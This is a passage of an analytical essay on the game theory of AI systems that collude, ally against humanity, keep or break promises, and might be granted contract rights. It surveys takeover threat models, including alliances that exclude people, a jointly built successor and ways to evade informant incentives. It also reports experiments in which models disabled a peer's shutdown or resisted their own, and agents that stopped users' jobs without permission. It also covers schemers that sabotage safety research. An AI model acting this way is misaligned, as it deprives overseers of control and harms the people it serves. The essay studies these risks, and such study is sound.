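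One useful difference between rivals can lower prices as much as several extra rivals. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, four identical patient agents charged 1.63. Two agents charged 1.62 when one of them was impatient, and 1.58 when one couldn't see the other's prices. Two best-response programs had a similar effect in Deshpande and Jacobson's five-firm market.

As with any rival offer, the system that offers better terms than the others helps workers only if it has room for them and they can reach it in time. It must also stay different from the others. Keppo and colleagues ask whether firms would deliberately make their pricing systems alike to collude. An owner could quickly make its system more like a rival's by switching to the rival's model or buying the same data. Governments could discourage this among firms' AI systems, for example by restricting the exchange of wage data.

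Telling AI agents not to collude might also work. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But a system with its own aims might ignore the instruction, and a firm that profits from collusion has little reason to give it.

An impatient AI system, one that gives little weight to the future, is more likely to outbid its rivals today, but it also has less reason to keep a promise that falls due next year. A worker who needs only a day's pay can take the higher offer, but someone who must retrain or move house for the job may do better with a more patient system that pays less.

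## When AI systems would ally against humans

AI systems that hold wages down still have to pay the people they hire. If they could take control of the land, energy and governments that people depend on, they might not have to bargain with people at all. Tacit collusion is poorly suited to taking control, because whoever succeeds may face no retaliation. To take control together, AI systems would need an alliance, meaning an agreement about what each will do and get.

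### Three parties and one prize

Suppose humanity and two AI systems, A and B, have a prize of 1 to divide. Any two can take all of it and leave the third with nothing. Godazgar and colleagues had people play this game for points, but here the prize is control of the world's resources.

If any two of the three parties can take the whole prize, some pair can always improve on the current division. Suppose each party has a third. AI systems A and B can exclude the humans and take half each. The humans can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both. B now has nothing, so it can offer the humans 0.5 and keep 0.5. The offers can continue indefinitely, because a division is stable only if every pair already has the whole prize between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to 3, but they always add up to 2, since each share belongs to two pairs and the shares add up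 to 1.

By this arithmetic, A and B have no more reason to ally with each other than with the humans. The bidding ends when two parties make a promise that both expect to hold. Suppose B and the humans are competing for A's help, and A thinks B would keep its word with probability 0.9 and the humans would with probability 0.6. Even if the humans offer A the whole prize, their offer is worth only 0.6 of the prize to A. B can beat it by offering 0.67, and the humans then get nothing. If A instead trusts the humans at 0.9 and B at 0.6, the humans can win A's help by offering 0.67 and keep a third of the prize.

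If nobody can make binding promises, the winners might divide the prize in proportion to their strength. If AI system A has a strength of 4, AI system B 3 and the humans 2, A would get 57 per cent of the prize after an alliance with B, but 67 per cent after one with the humans. B would get 43 per cent with A and 60 per cent with the humans. Both AI systems would prefer to ally with the humans because the humans are the weaker partner, and the humans would do better with B than with A. But if A's strength rose above 5, it could defeat the other two together and wouldn't need an ally.

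### Why AI systems might choose each other

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can safely use very capable AI systems without trusting them. Different systems would compete to propose plans and find faults in them, and people would choose which to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, people are unlikely to find a set-up in which they inform. The systems don't need similar goals or loyalty to one another to cooperate, as long as each prefers a share of the gains to nothing.

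Yudkowsky thinks a coalition of AI systems would exclude people because the systems could predict one another's behaviour and people couldn't predict theirs. If people could predict the systems, he adds, they could negotiate with one and wouldn't need several. On this view, people who need to play AI systems off against each other would struggle to do it, because they can't predict what the systems will do.

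In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues from a more familiar example, oligarchs who hate one another but still exploit their country's poor together. Ruthenis thinks this happens because powerful parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak, so they have more chances to protect their own interests in the final deal.

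The essay imagines a tribe that offers to help one of two rival colonial powers trap the other. The offer is good, but the two powers meet several times before either sees the tribe again. One power hints at the offer to gain an advantage in other talks. Its rival works out the tribe's plan and makes the first power a better offer, and the two divide the territory. If human negotiators met AI systems once a week while the systems exchanged offers every minute, the systems could revise their own deal about 10,000 times between meetings.

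A commenter objected that rival colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies. Some Native American peoples, such as the Cherokee, fared much better than others, such as the Pequot, partly, the commenter thought, because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter did not claim that they generally had.

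In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, compared AI systems to prosecutors and defence lawyers. These lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the people they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers couldn't kill everyone else if they joined forces. Frequent contact between insiders is therefore more dangerous when outsiders can no longer punish them.

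### Predicting each other and building a successor

Ruthenis also explains two more technical arguments, treating them as plausible but unnecessary. One is that AI systems will reason more alike as they improve, because in any situation some actions serve a given goal better than others. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, much as you could predict an exact copy of yourself. The systems might therefore form an alliance without exchanging messages.

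Predicting each other's choices isn't enough for AI systems to ally against humans, because a system that expects another to join might gain by betraying it. Suppose people reward any system that informs on a conspirator, and a system's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other joins the alliance | The other informs |
|---|---|---|
| **This system joins** | 50 | 0 |
| **This system informs** | 60 | 10 |

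Each system gets 10 more by informing than by joining, whatever the other does. If each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, both inform and get 10. But suppose each believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *m*. Joining is then worth 50*m*, while informing is worth 10*m* + 60(1 − *m*), so joining is better if *m* is above 0.6.

Exact copies would easily pass that test, but systems from different developers might not. People could raise the threshold to 0.71 by increasing the informer's payoff from 60 to 100. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat your own choice as evidence of someone else's, and AI systems might too.

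The other argument is about what happens after an alliance wins, when its members could turn on each other. To prevent this, they could build a new system that pursues a mixture of their aims, weighted 60 to 40 for example, and give it control of everything. Each would check the design first, so they wouldn't have to trust each other afterwards. People couldn't take part, because they don't know how to specify their own values precisely or verify that a system shares them. If they did, they could have built a trustworthy system in the first place.

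An AI system that solved this problem could share the solution with people, but Ruthenis sees no reason for it to, since admitting another party would mean smaller shares. In the three-party game, however, people can replace a partner rather than join as an extra one. The system with a weight of 40 would do better in an equal partnership with humanity, if the two could win and people could trust the solution it gave them. Ruthenis also concedes that each AI system might try to rig the successor while they built it, but expects them to manage that risk at least as well as governments manage treaties.

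### Whether AI systems are in a zero-sum conflict

Some people expect AI systems to fight each other because each would want the whole universe for its own projects. They call this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two AI systems in a strictly zero-sum game could never both gain from an alliance. If the winner of control gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 when people switch them off, then tossing a coin for control is worth 0 to each, the same as being switched off.

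A system that wants resources for its own projects does equally badly whether its rival gets them or nobody does. If each system gets 1 for winning the resources and 0 otherwise, tossing a coin for them is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer that to being switched off, which is worth 0. Only systems with exactly opposite aims would have no common interest.

Defenders of the zero-sum view can point out that the prize never disappears, because humanity gets it if the AI systems don't. But the conflict is then the three-party game, in which any two parties gain by excluding the third, so we can't predict from strict rivalry which two will join forces.

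An alliance that won control would still have to decide how much to take from people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a resource-seeking superintelligence and finds that, under fairly weak conditions, it would not take everything. One reason is that a ruler with a stake in everything people produce gains by leaving them able to produce it. That matters less once machines do most of the work. Thompson also draws on the idea that competing jurisdictions treat people better because people can move between them. If the AI systems in charge of those jurisdictions allied, people would lose that protection.

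### Coalitions that include people

Drexler did not accept Yudkowsky's objection as an argument. He wanted explicit assumptions, and held that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. He claims that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so describing a similar arrangement that wouldn't does not refute him. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that matter for preventing collusion.

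| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any two can communicate freely | They have few, limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
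| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

A company that uses AI systems to answer separate questions can choose most of the conditions on the right. AI systems that compete to hire people would probably meet most of the conditions on the left, because there would be few such systems, with similar training, and they would see one another's offers every day. Drexler's approach is therefore more useful when AI systems are tools than when they are counterparts with aims of their own.

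Yudkowsky conceded that people might be able to keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating. He asked what people would do with those systems before someone built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler proposed using them to help design and build physical defences first, so that whatever stronger systems planned would have limited effect.

A more hopeful reply is that some AI systems will care about people at least a little. Two of them might both want to keep people alive, but one might want to make them less happy and the other happier. Their obvious compromise is to keep people alive and leave their happiness alone. Systems like these could form a coalition with humanity, while the indifferent ones would have only a temporary alliance against it. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This reply depends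 on the systems having different faults. If their developers all made the same mistake in training, a compromise between the systems would preserve that mistake.

People may be able to win over even an indifferent system. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems deceiving their developers and taking over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded that people would have much better defences by then. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay and objected that the same AI systems would be developing those defences. In the discussion of the post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that several misaligned systems would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

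Another researcher, Tom Davidson, asked why AI systems would side with each other rather than with some group of people. If even one faction of AI systems sided with people, it could expose all the others. Davidson also thought AI systems would find it no easier to communicate with each other than with people. People can make their offers openly and back them with law, while conspirators have no court to enforce their promises to one another. Davidson noted that revolutionaries often turn on each other.

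The risk of exposure rises quickly with the number of AI systems in a conspiracy. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. If the 20 are near-copies that behave like two independent systems, the chance is 19 per cent.

A commenter called GideonF added that people might outbid the alliance. An AI system that joined two others could expect a third of the universe's resources, but people might offer it 80 per cent to help defeat the other two. Even if the alliance were certain to win and share fairly, the human offer would be better if there were more than a 42 per cent chance that people would win and honour it.

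Finnveden agreed that people should try to make deals but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. Once AI systems passed some level of ability, people might also be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others. And the conspiring systems wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

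Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that the offer might not have to be large. Suppose an AI system values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so that each extra unit matters less to it. This system would value a guaranteed eighth of the world as much as a one-in-two chance of getting half, since each is worth about 0.35 to it. A system that valued every unit equally would want a guaranteed quarter. Finnveden accepted this, and had limited his own argument to systems that always want more.

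Ruthenis, who also took part, raised the more basic problem that people can't verify or enforce a superintelligent system's promises, so it could betray them once they were no longer useful. Any tool it gave them for checking its honesty might be a trick. This objection is hardest to answer when one system is far more capable than everyone else. If several are closely matched, the one that sides with people may still need their help against the others. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has two strong competitors only a month behind the leader.

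### How AI models treat one another

Davidson's argument depends on one AI system being willing to expose another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper from a team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, suggests that current models may hesitate to do so even when they have nothing to gain by protecting the other system. The team gave eight models from six developers routine tasks, such as grading another model's work or managing the files that contained that model. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes did.

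Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to do the task. The models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often. Some also resisted their own shutdown more when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro resisted in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent without.

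Google DeepMind had traced much of the earlier evidence that models resist their own shutdown to instructions that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions did not do this. She also said the team did not know why the models behaved this way. The models might have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data, or applying too broadly their safety training against causing harm. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the behavior might be "something resembling AI solidarity".

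Later tests make solidarity a less likely explanation for why models protect each other. When four models graded a human employee who would lose their job for a low score, they protected the human about as much as they protected an AI peer. If current models favour whoever they are evaluating, they aren't siding with AI systems against people. But this habit could still weaken Davidson's safeguard, since a model might be reluctant to report another model.

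Favouritism also depends on the task. Models that judge writing tend to prefer their own, but *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no such bias when four models revised text to meet easily checked requirements. Models have also betrayed one another for profit, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine game. None of these experiments offered a model a share in control over people, so they are weak evidence about whether a future system would accept one.

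### When AI systems fail to agree

AI systems that wanted an alliance might still fail to agree on its terms. Suppose systems A and B could gain 100 by working together. A would supply most of the computing power and thinks it should get 70. B believes in equal shares and won't take less than 50. Their demands add up to 120, so they make no deal, although both would gain from either split.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even superintelligent systems could fail in this way. A system might refuse every offer it considers unfair, because others would exploit it if it were known to give in. Two systems might also start from different assumptions about when a threat is a bluff. They could try to agree on a standard of fairness, but any standard would favour one of them, so they would have the same dispute again.

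Torges expects more failures between systems that different developers have trained separately, because each will have learned to reach agreement with counterparts like those in its own training. People from different cultures also bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Average offers from Western students are typically 42 to 48 per cent, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

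People wouldn't necessarily benefit if AI systems failed to agree. Torges mainly worries that the systems would go to war, and he cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments that dreaded nuclear war came close to starting one. He proposes that developers make their systems compatible or build a single system together. Either would make war less likely, but compatible systems could also agree more easily on how to divide what belongs to people, and a single joint system would leave people with no rival system to turn to.

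## Whether one lasting counterpart keeps its word better than many

A single AI system would leave people with no rival to turn to, but it might keep its promises more reliably than several competing systems would. If it broke a promise, it would risk losing all of humanity's future dealings with AI, while each competitor would risk only its share of them.

### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose an AI system gains 10 in every period in which people work for it, and could gain 40 once by breaking a promise, for example by cancelling their pensions. If people would then never work for it again, breaking the promise costs it

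10 × (δ + δ² + …) = 10δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is its discount factor. At 0.9 the cost is 90, so the system keeps its promise even if no court would make it. In general, a promise enforces itself when the discounted value of future dealings is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

If four rivals share the same dealings, each gains 2.5 a period and has 22.5 to lose. A rival that can still gain 40 by breaking its promise will break it. To keep its promise, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.94, compared with 0.8 for the single system.

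But the gain from breaking a promise may shrink too. A rival that employs a quarter of the workers can cancel only a quarter of the pensions. It would gain 10 but lose 22.5, which is enough to deter it. Rivalry therefore weakens promises mainly where a small system could do as much harm as a large one. For instance, an AI system that handles a quarter of a town's payments might have access to every bank account in the town.

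Competition can also reduce the total value at stake. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms that promise good quality when no court will enforce the promise. If competition drives the price down to cost, a firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers get good quality only if they pay a premium that a cheating firm would forfeit. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

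For workers, the equivalent of paying a premium is accepting a lower wage. Say a technician's work is worth 60 a period to an AI system, which could save 90 once by skimping on safety measures that the technician can't check. If competition has raised the wage to 60, the system has no future gains to lose, so it skimps. At a wage of 50, its future gains are worth 90, which is just enough to deter it from skimping. A single buyer that pays 40 would lose future gains worth 180. A monopsony's low wage therefore makes its promises more believable, and a technician might reasonably prefer 50 with the safety measures to 60 without them.

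Klein and Leffler assume that all customers hear about cheating at once and that a cheat can't return to the industry under a new name. When news spreads less well, they point out, large firms are easier to discipline, because a customer's friends and family are more likely to use the same firm. This favours a single AI counterpart. The premium also has to outweigh what a firm could gain by expanding while it cheats. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a high enough premium works as long as the firm can't add more than 20 times its usual sales. Software that copies itself might be able to expand that fast, though few factories could.

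### Whether people would carry out the threat

A promise is self-enforcing only if people really would stop dealing with a system that cheated them. Suppose they gain 30 a period from a sole AI system, and their discount factor is also 0.9. If they left it for ever, they would lose future gains worth 270. After breaking its promise, the system could offer to carry on as before, and people would be better off accepting. If it expects them to accept, the threat of leaving doesn't deter it.

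A boycott of six periods would be enough, since the system would lose 42. But people would lose 127, so they would be tempted to end it early. With four equally good systems to choose from, people lose only what it takes to switch. Each system then has less at stake, but the threat of people leaving is more credible.

People can also come to trust a sole counterpart too much. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) builds on an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose a careful system delivers what it promised in 90 per cent of periods and a careless one in 50 per cent, and people initially think a system is equally likely to be either. After ten successes in a row, they are 99.7 per cent sure that it is careful. One failure lowers this only to 98.6 per cent, because they attribute it to bad luck, so a monopolist in this position loses almost nothing by taking less care.

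Rivals change this because people can compare systems. They prefer a system they trust at 99.7 per cent to one they trust at 98.6 per cent, so in Hörner's main case customers leave after a single failure. That threat keeps firms careful, but it also ruins good firms that have bad luck. In the example, only 35 per cent of careful systems would survive ten periods. Hörner's customers can switch freely, so high switching costs would weaken the threat. Excessive trust is less of a problem for promises that people can easily check, such as the payment of wages.

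### Merchants who punished together

People could make a threat more believable by organising. Medieval merchants faced a similar problem when they traded in foreign cities whose rulers could rob them. The economists Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds solved this problem, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* develops the argument.

A lone merchant's boycott fails when trade is plentiful, because losing one merchant hardly matters to the ruler. Suppose an AI system gains an average of 10 a period from each of 100 technicians, but only 1 from the last one it hired, because it filled the most valuable jobs first. If it cheats that last technician out of 40 and only that technician leaves, it loses future work worth 9. If all 100 leave, it loses 9,000, which is more than the 4,000 it would gain by taking 40 from every technician.

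A successful boycott tempts merchants to break it, because when few merchants are left, the ruler values each one more and can credibly promise to treat them well. Guilds therefore disciplined their members. When German towns stopped selling food to Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers and expelled the merchants of Bremen, who had refused to take part.

Bruges treated foreign merchants better when they could act together. In 1280 German traders joined most of the other foreign merchants in leaving Bruges over its abuses. After they all returned, the city respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association had no power over German merchants elsewhere. By 1307 the German towns could enforce a boycott by themselves, and Bruges gave in after two years. When they launched another in 1358, Cologne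 refused Bruges's offer of special privileges, and Bruges settled in 1360.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this account. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members who broke ranks.

The guilds are better evidence about punishing one counterpart among several than about punishing the only one. When the ruler of Sicily doubled a tariff on Jewish traders around 1050, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he backed down after a year. In 1280 the merchants who left Bruges moved to nearby Aardenburg. People who depended on a single AI system would have no such alternative, so a guild could coordinate their boycott but not make it easy to bear.

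### Stationary and roving bandits

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument for a single lasting ruler in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He asked why many Chinese people in the 1920s preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to roving bandits such as White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything because the next one would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit, who expects to rob the same people every year, takes only part of what they produce so that they keep producing. He also protects them from other thieves.

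In a simple illustration, people produce 100 if nobody takes anything, and 1 less for every percentage point of their output that bandits take. A single bandit gets the most by taking 50 per cent. People then produce 50, of which he gets 25 and they keep 25. If four bandits tax the same people and each chooses the rate that is best for him, each takes 20 per cent. People then produce 20 and keep 4, and the four bandits together get only 16.

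More employers usually make workers better off because each employer needs their consent. Bandits don't need consent, so more of them make people worse off. More users also do more harm to any resource they can draw on without paying for the damage, such as a fishing ground or the beaver of the Canadian fur trade. Several AI systems could compete for technicians and still exhaust a town's water. A single system that expected to need the water next year would have a reason to save some.

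But Olson thought a stationary bandit would still take as much as he could without shrinking his own revenue, and that no judge could hold him to a promise because he could overrule every judge. The bandit also has reason to confiscate anything worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it. A farm worth 100 that yields 15 a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to stay for ten years, but not from one who expects to stay for five. Olson argued that subjects therefore had a selfish reason to wish their king a long life.

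Olson found lasting rights to property and contract only in secure democracies. He argued that such democracies tend to arise where no group can overpower the others, as in England after 1689, and where the groups are too intermingled to divide the territory into small dictatorships. By this reasoning, one lasting AI ruler is better than several that plunder at will, but several evenly matched AI systems that have to share institutions could be better still.

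### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios in which users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each scenario, it compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

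The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did when separate agents could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, someone had usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it often arrived after that agent had acted.

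Larger groups could also leave work undone. With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group could gain while some users lost.

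These agents served human users and had no aims of their own, so the experiments measure coordination, not whether an AI system would keep a promise it could gain by breaking. Much of the coordinator's advantage disappeared when Paliskara and colleagues gave the separate agents better rules. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator. In the group orders, stopping agents from checking out before they had read their messages helped. People may therefore be able to get the benefits of coordination without handing everything to one system, although agents that coordinate well could also collude more easily.

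### Whose reputation it is

A reputation deters cheating only if the cheat can't easily escape it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model AI agents that can abandon one identity and start again under another. They find that a better reputation is worth more to keep but also more tempting to exploit, because people entrust more to its owner.

For example, an agent might earn a fee of 5 on every 100 that people entrust to it, when it could steal 55 instead. If it handles 100, stealing gains it an extra 50 but costs it 65, which is 45 in lost future fees plus 20 to set up a new identity. It is therefore better off honest. If it handles 1,000, stealing gains it an extra 500 and costs it only 470, because the new identity still costs 20. A deposit of 10 per cent, which it forfeits by cheating, would be enough to make honesty the better choice again. Gatta and colleagues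 note that deposits also make honest business more expensive.

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record, but doesn't necessarily tie either to an accountable person or company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that an agent could build up a good record under a valid identity before someone secretly swaps the model behind it. According to *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), an agent can also outlive the model version or the computer it started on.

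Whether an AI system with its own aims keeps its word depends partly on whether it cares what happens to its successors. Suppose each period brings a 20 per cent chance that its developer will retrain it to want something else. If it doesn't care what happens after that, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Future dealings are then worth 26 instead of 90, so it will break a promise for a gain of 40. A chance of being retired would have the same effect. A successor with the same aims would lengthen the system's horizon, as an heir does for Olson's king.

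If people respond to one copy's broken promise by boycotting every copy of that AI system, copies with shared aims have a great deal to lose from breaking one. But a copy that cares only about its own task will ignore the other copies' losses, just as a rival system would.

In *Incentives and reputation when names can be replaced*, Vial and Zurita (2013) find that letting firms start afresh under a new name generally weakens their incentives, but can sometimes be the only way out of a trap in which a firm makes little effort.

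### A reputation shared by all AI systems

If people can't tell AI systems apart, they may judge them all by the behaviour of a few. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) models groups in which outsiders know only part of each member's record and infer the rest from the group's past.

Suppose a person who gives an AI system an important job gains 10 if it behaves well and loses 10 if it cheats, while a minor job brings the person 4 if the system behaves well and 2 if it cheats. The important job is then worth offering only if the system has at least a two-thirds chance of behaving well. If people think half of all AI systems cheat, an honest newcomer gets only minor jobs and so has less to gain by staying honest.

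In Tirole's model, a single burst of cheating can ruin a group's reputation permanently. Members with a record of cheating have little reason to reform, and newcomers cheat too because they are distrusted anyway. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse this. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, similarly finds that a trusted group can stay trustworthy when conditions worsen and that a distrusted one may not recover when they improve.

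AI systems could form a collective reputation in this way, but it would do little to discipline them if each system bore only a small part of the damage it did. Tirole's solution is for the group to remove its bad members. Car buyers don't know who built their car, but the manufacturer can dismiss careless workers. Developers could withdraw a model that cheats. AI systems with their own aims might police one another to protect their shared reputation, although a group organised well enough to do that could also organise against people.

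### When an AI system no longer needs people

Every reputation depends on future dealings. If both sides know which period will be the last, the AI system has no reason to keep a promise in it. People who foresee this won't deal with the system in that period, so the period before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out dealings in each earlier period in turn.

Growing automation can have this effect without a fixed end date. Suppose an AI system gains 10 from people in this period and 10 per cent less in each later one, because machines gradually take over. If people kept dealing with it, its future dealings would be worth 43 now, more than the 40 it could gain by breaking a promise. One period later they would be worth only 38, and it would break the promise. If people see this coming, they will stop dealing with it before then. It therefore has no future dealings to protect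 and breaks the promise at once.

People might get more reliable treatment from a system that can't predict when it will be able to do without them. If the system's gains stay at 10 for as long as it needs people, but it could stop needing them at any time, the promise holds as long as the chance of this is below about 11 per cent a period.

Competition doesn't keep AI systems to their promises if better machines let them all stop needing people at about the same time. If some still need people, those systems have a reason to keep their promises for longer, but people would have to identify them and switch to them before the others cheated. In either case, people are safer if they collect what a system owes them while it still needs them, in a form it can't seize later.

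A system that no longer needs people may still need other AI systems. Suppose their business is worth 5 a period to it, and they would refuse to deal with a system that broke its promises. If it would lose 45 by breaking a promise and gain only 40, it would keep the promise. A sole AI system has no other AI systems to deal with, so it lacks this reason to keep its word. But where there are many systems, the others might conclude only that the promise-breaker cheats those who can't retaliate, and continue to deal with it.

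## Law, contracts and promises between humans and AI systems

Courts can make promises reliable even when reputation can't, by making whoever breaks a contract pay for the loss. This lets strangers who will never meet again trade with each other. AI systems can't make enforceable contracts under present law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes a catastrophic conflict between AI systems and people more likely.

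### Conflict under present law

The law treats an AI system as property. Its developer may switch it off, retrain it or delete it, and the police would help the developer if the system resisted. The developer often has a reason to take one of these steps. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A system with its own aims can therefore expect to lose everything, and anyone who might side with the developer is a potential enemy of the system.

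In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could each have had 3,000 by keeping the peace. Only the order of the payoffs matters, which follows from assuming that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than being attacked.

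Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the right let a system that worked for humans keep 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The system would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the system needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also gain by repealing the right later, so the system would have reason to doubt that it would last.

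### What contract rights change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems some of the rights companies have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be useless, since the victim might have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every such trade.

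An attacker still gains 5,000 but ends all trade. Each side earns 5,001 from 1,667 trades, so two sides that expect to trade for long enough would rather not fight.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades is enough. If both sides discounted the future by 10 per cent a year, they would have to trade about 160 times a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that trade has to be frequent or valuable to prevent an attack. It also has to stay valuable, so Salib and Goldstein rely on people keeping a comparative advantage in some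 work.

Even then, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should choose trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while people could still make AI systems work without pay. Giving up that advantage would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise alone.

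Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights would make little difference to AI systems that people can easily control, or to systems that could defeat humanity with almost no losses of their own. For systems in between, the rights could backfire if a system used its income to become that powerful and then attacked. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have done any harm yet. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, because copies that coordinate could undo the incentives for peace.

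### One AI player or several

The model treats all AI systems as a single player. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be realistic, because copies with the same goals could act as one, and because the first very capable system might discourage investment in others.

With several independent systems, an attack might be worth less than 5,000, because the attacker could also have to fight systems that want to keep trading with people. But one attacker is enough to start a war. If each of ten systems independently has a 5 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. People who couldn't tell the systems apart might retaliate against all of them, which would give even a system that had kept every contract some reason to strike first.

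### Deals with AI systems too weak to take over

Developers could make some deals without waiting for new rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers to AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect newer models to replace it, and their aims may be quite different. It could help those models in the hope of a reward, but they don't exist yet and so can't promise it anything, whereas people can.

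In one possible deal, an AI system would reveal how its aims differ from its developer's, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew of. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represented the system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side. This delay wouldn't suit a system that wanted its reward soon.

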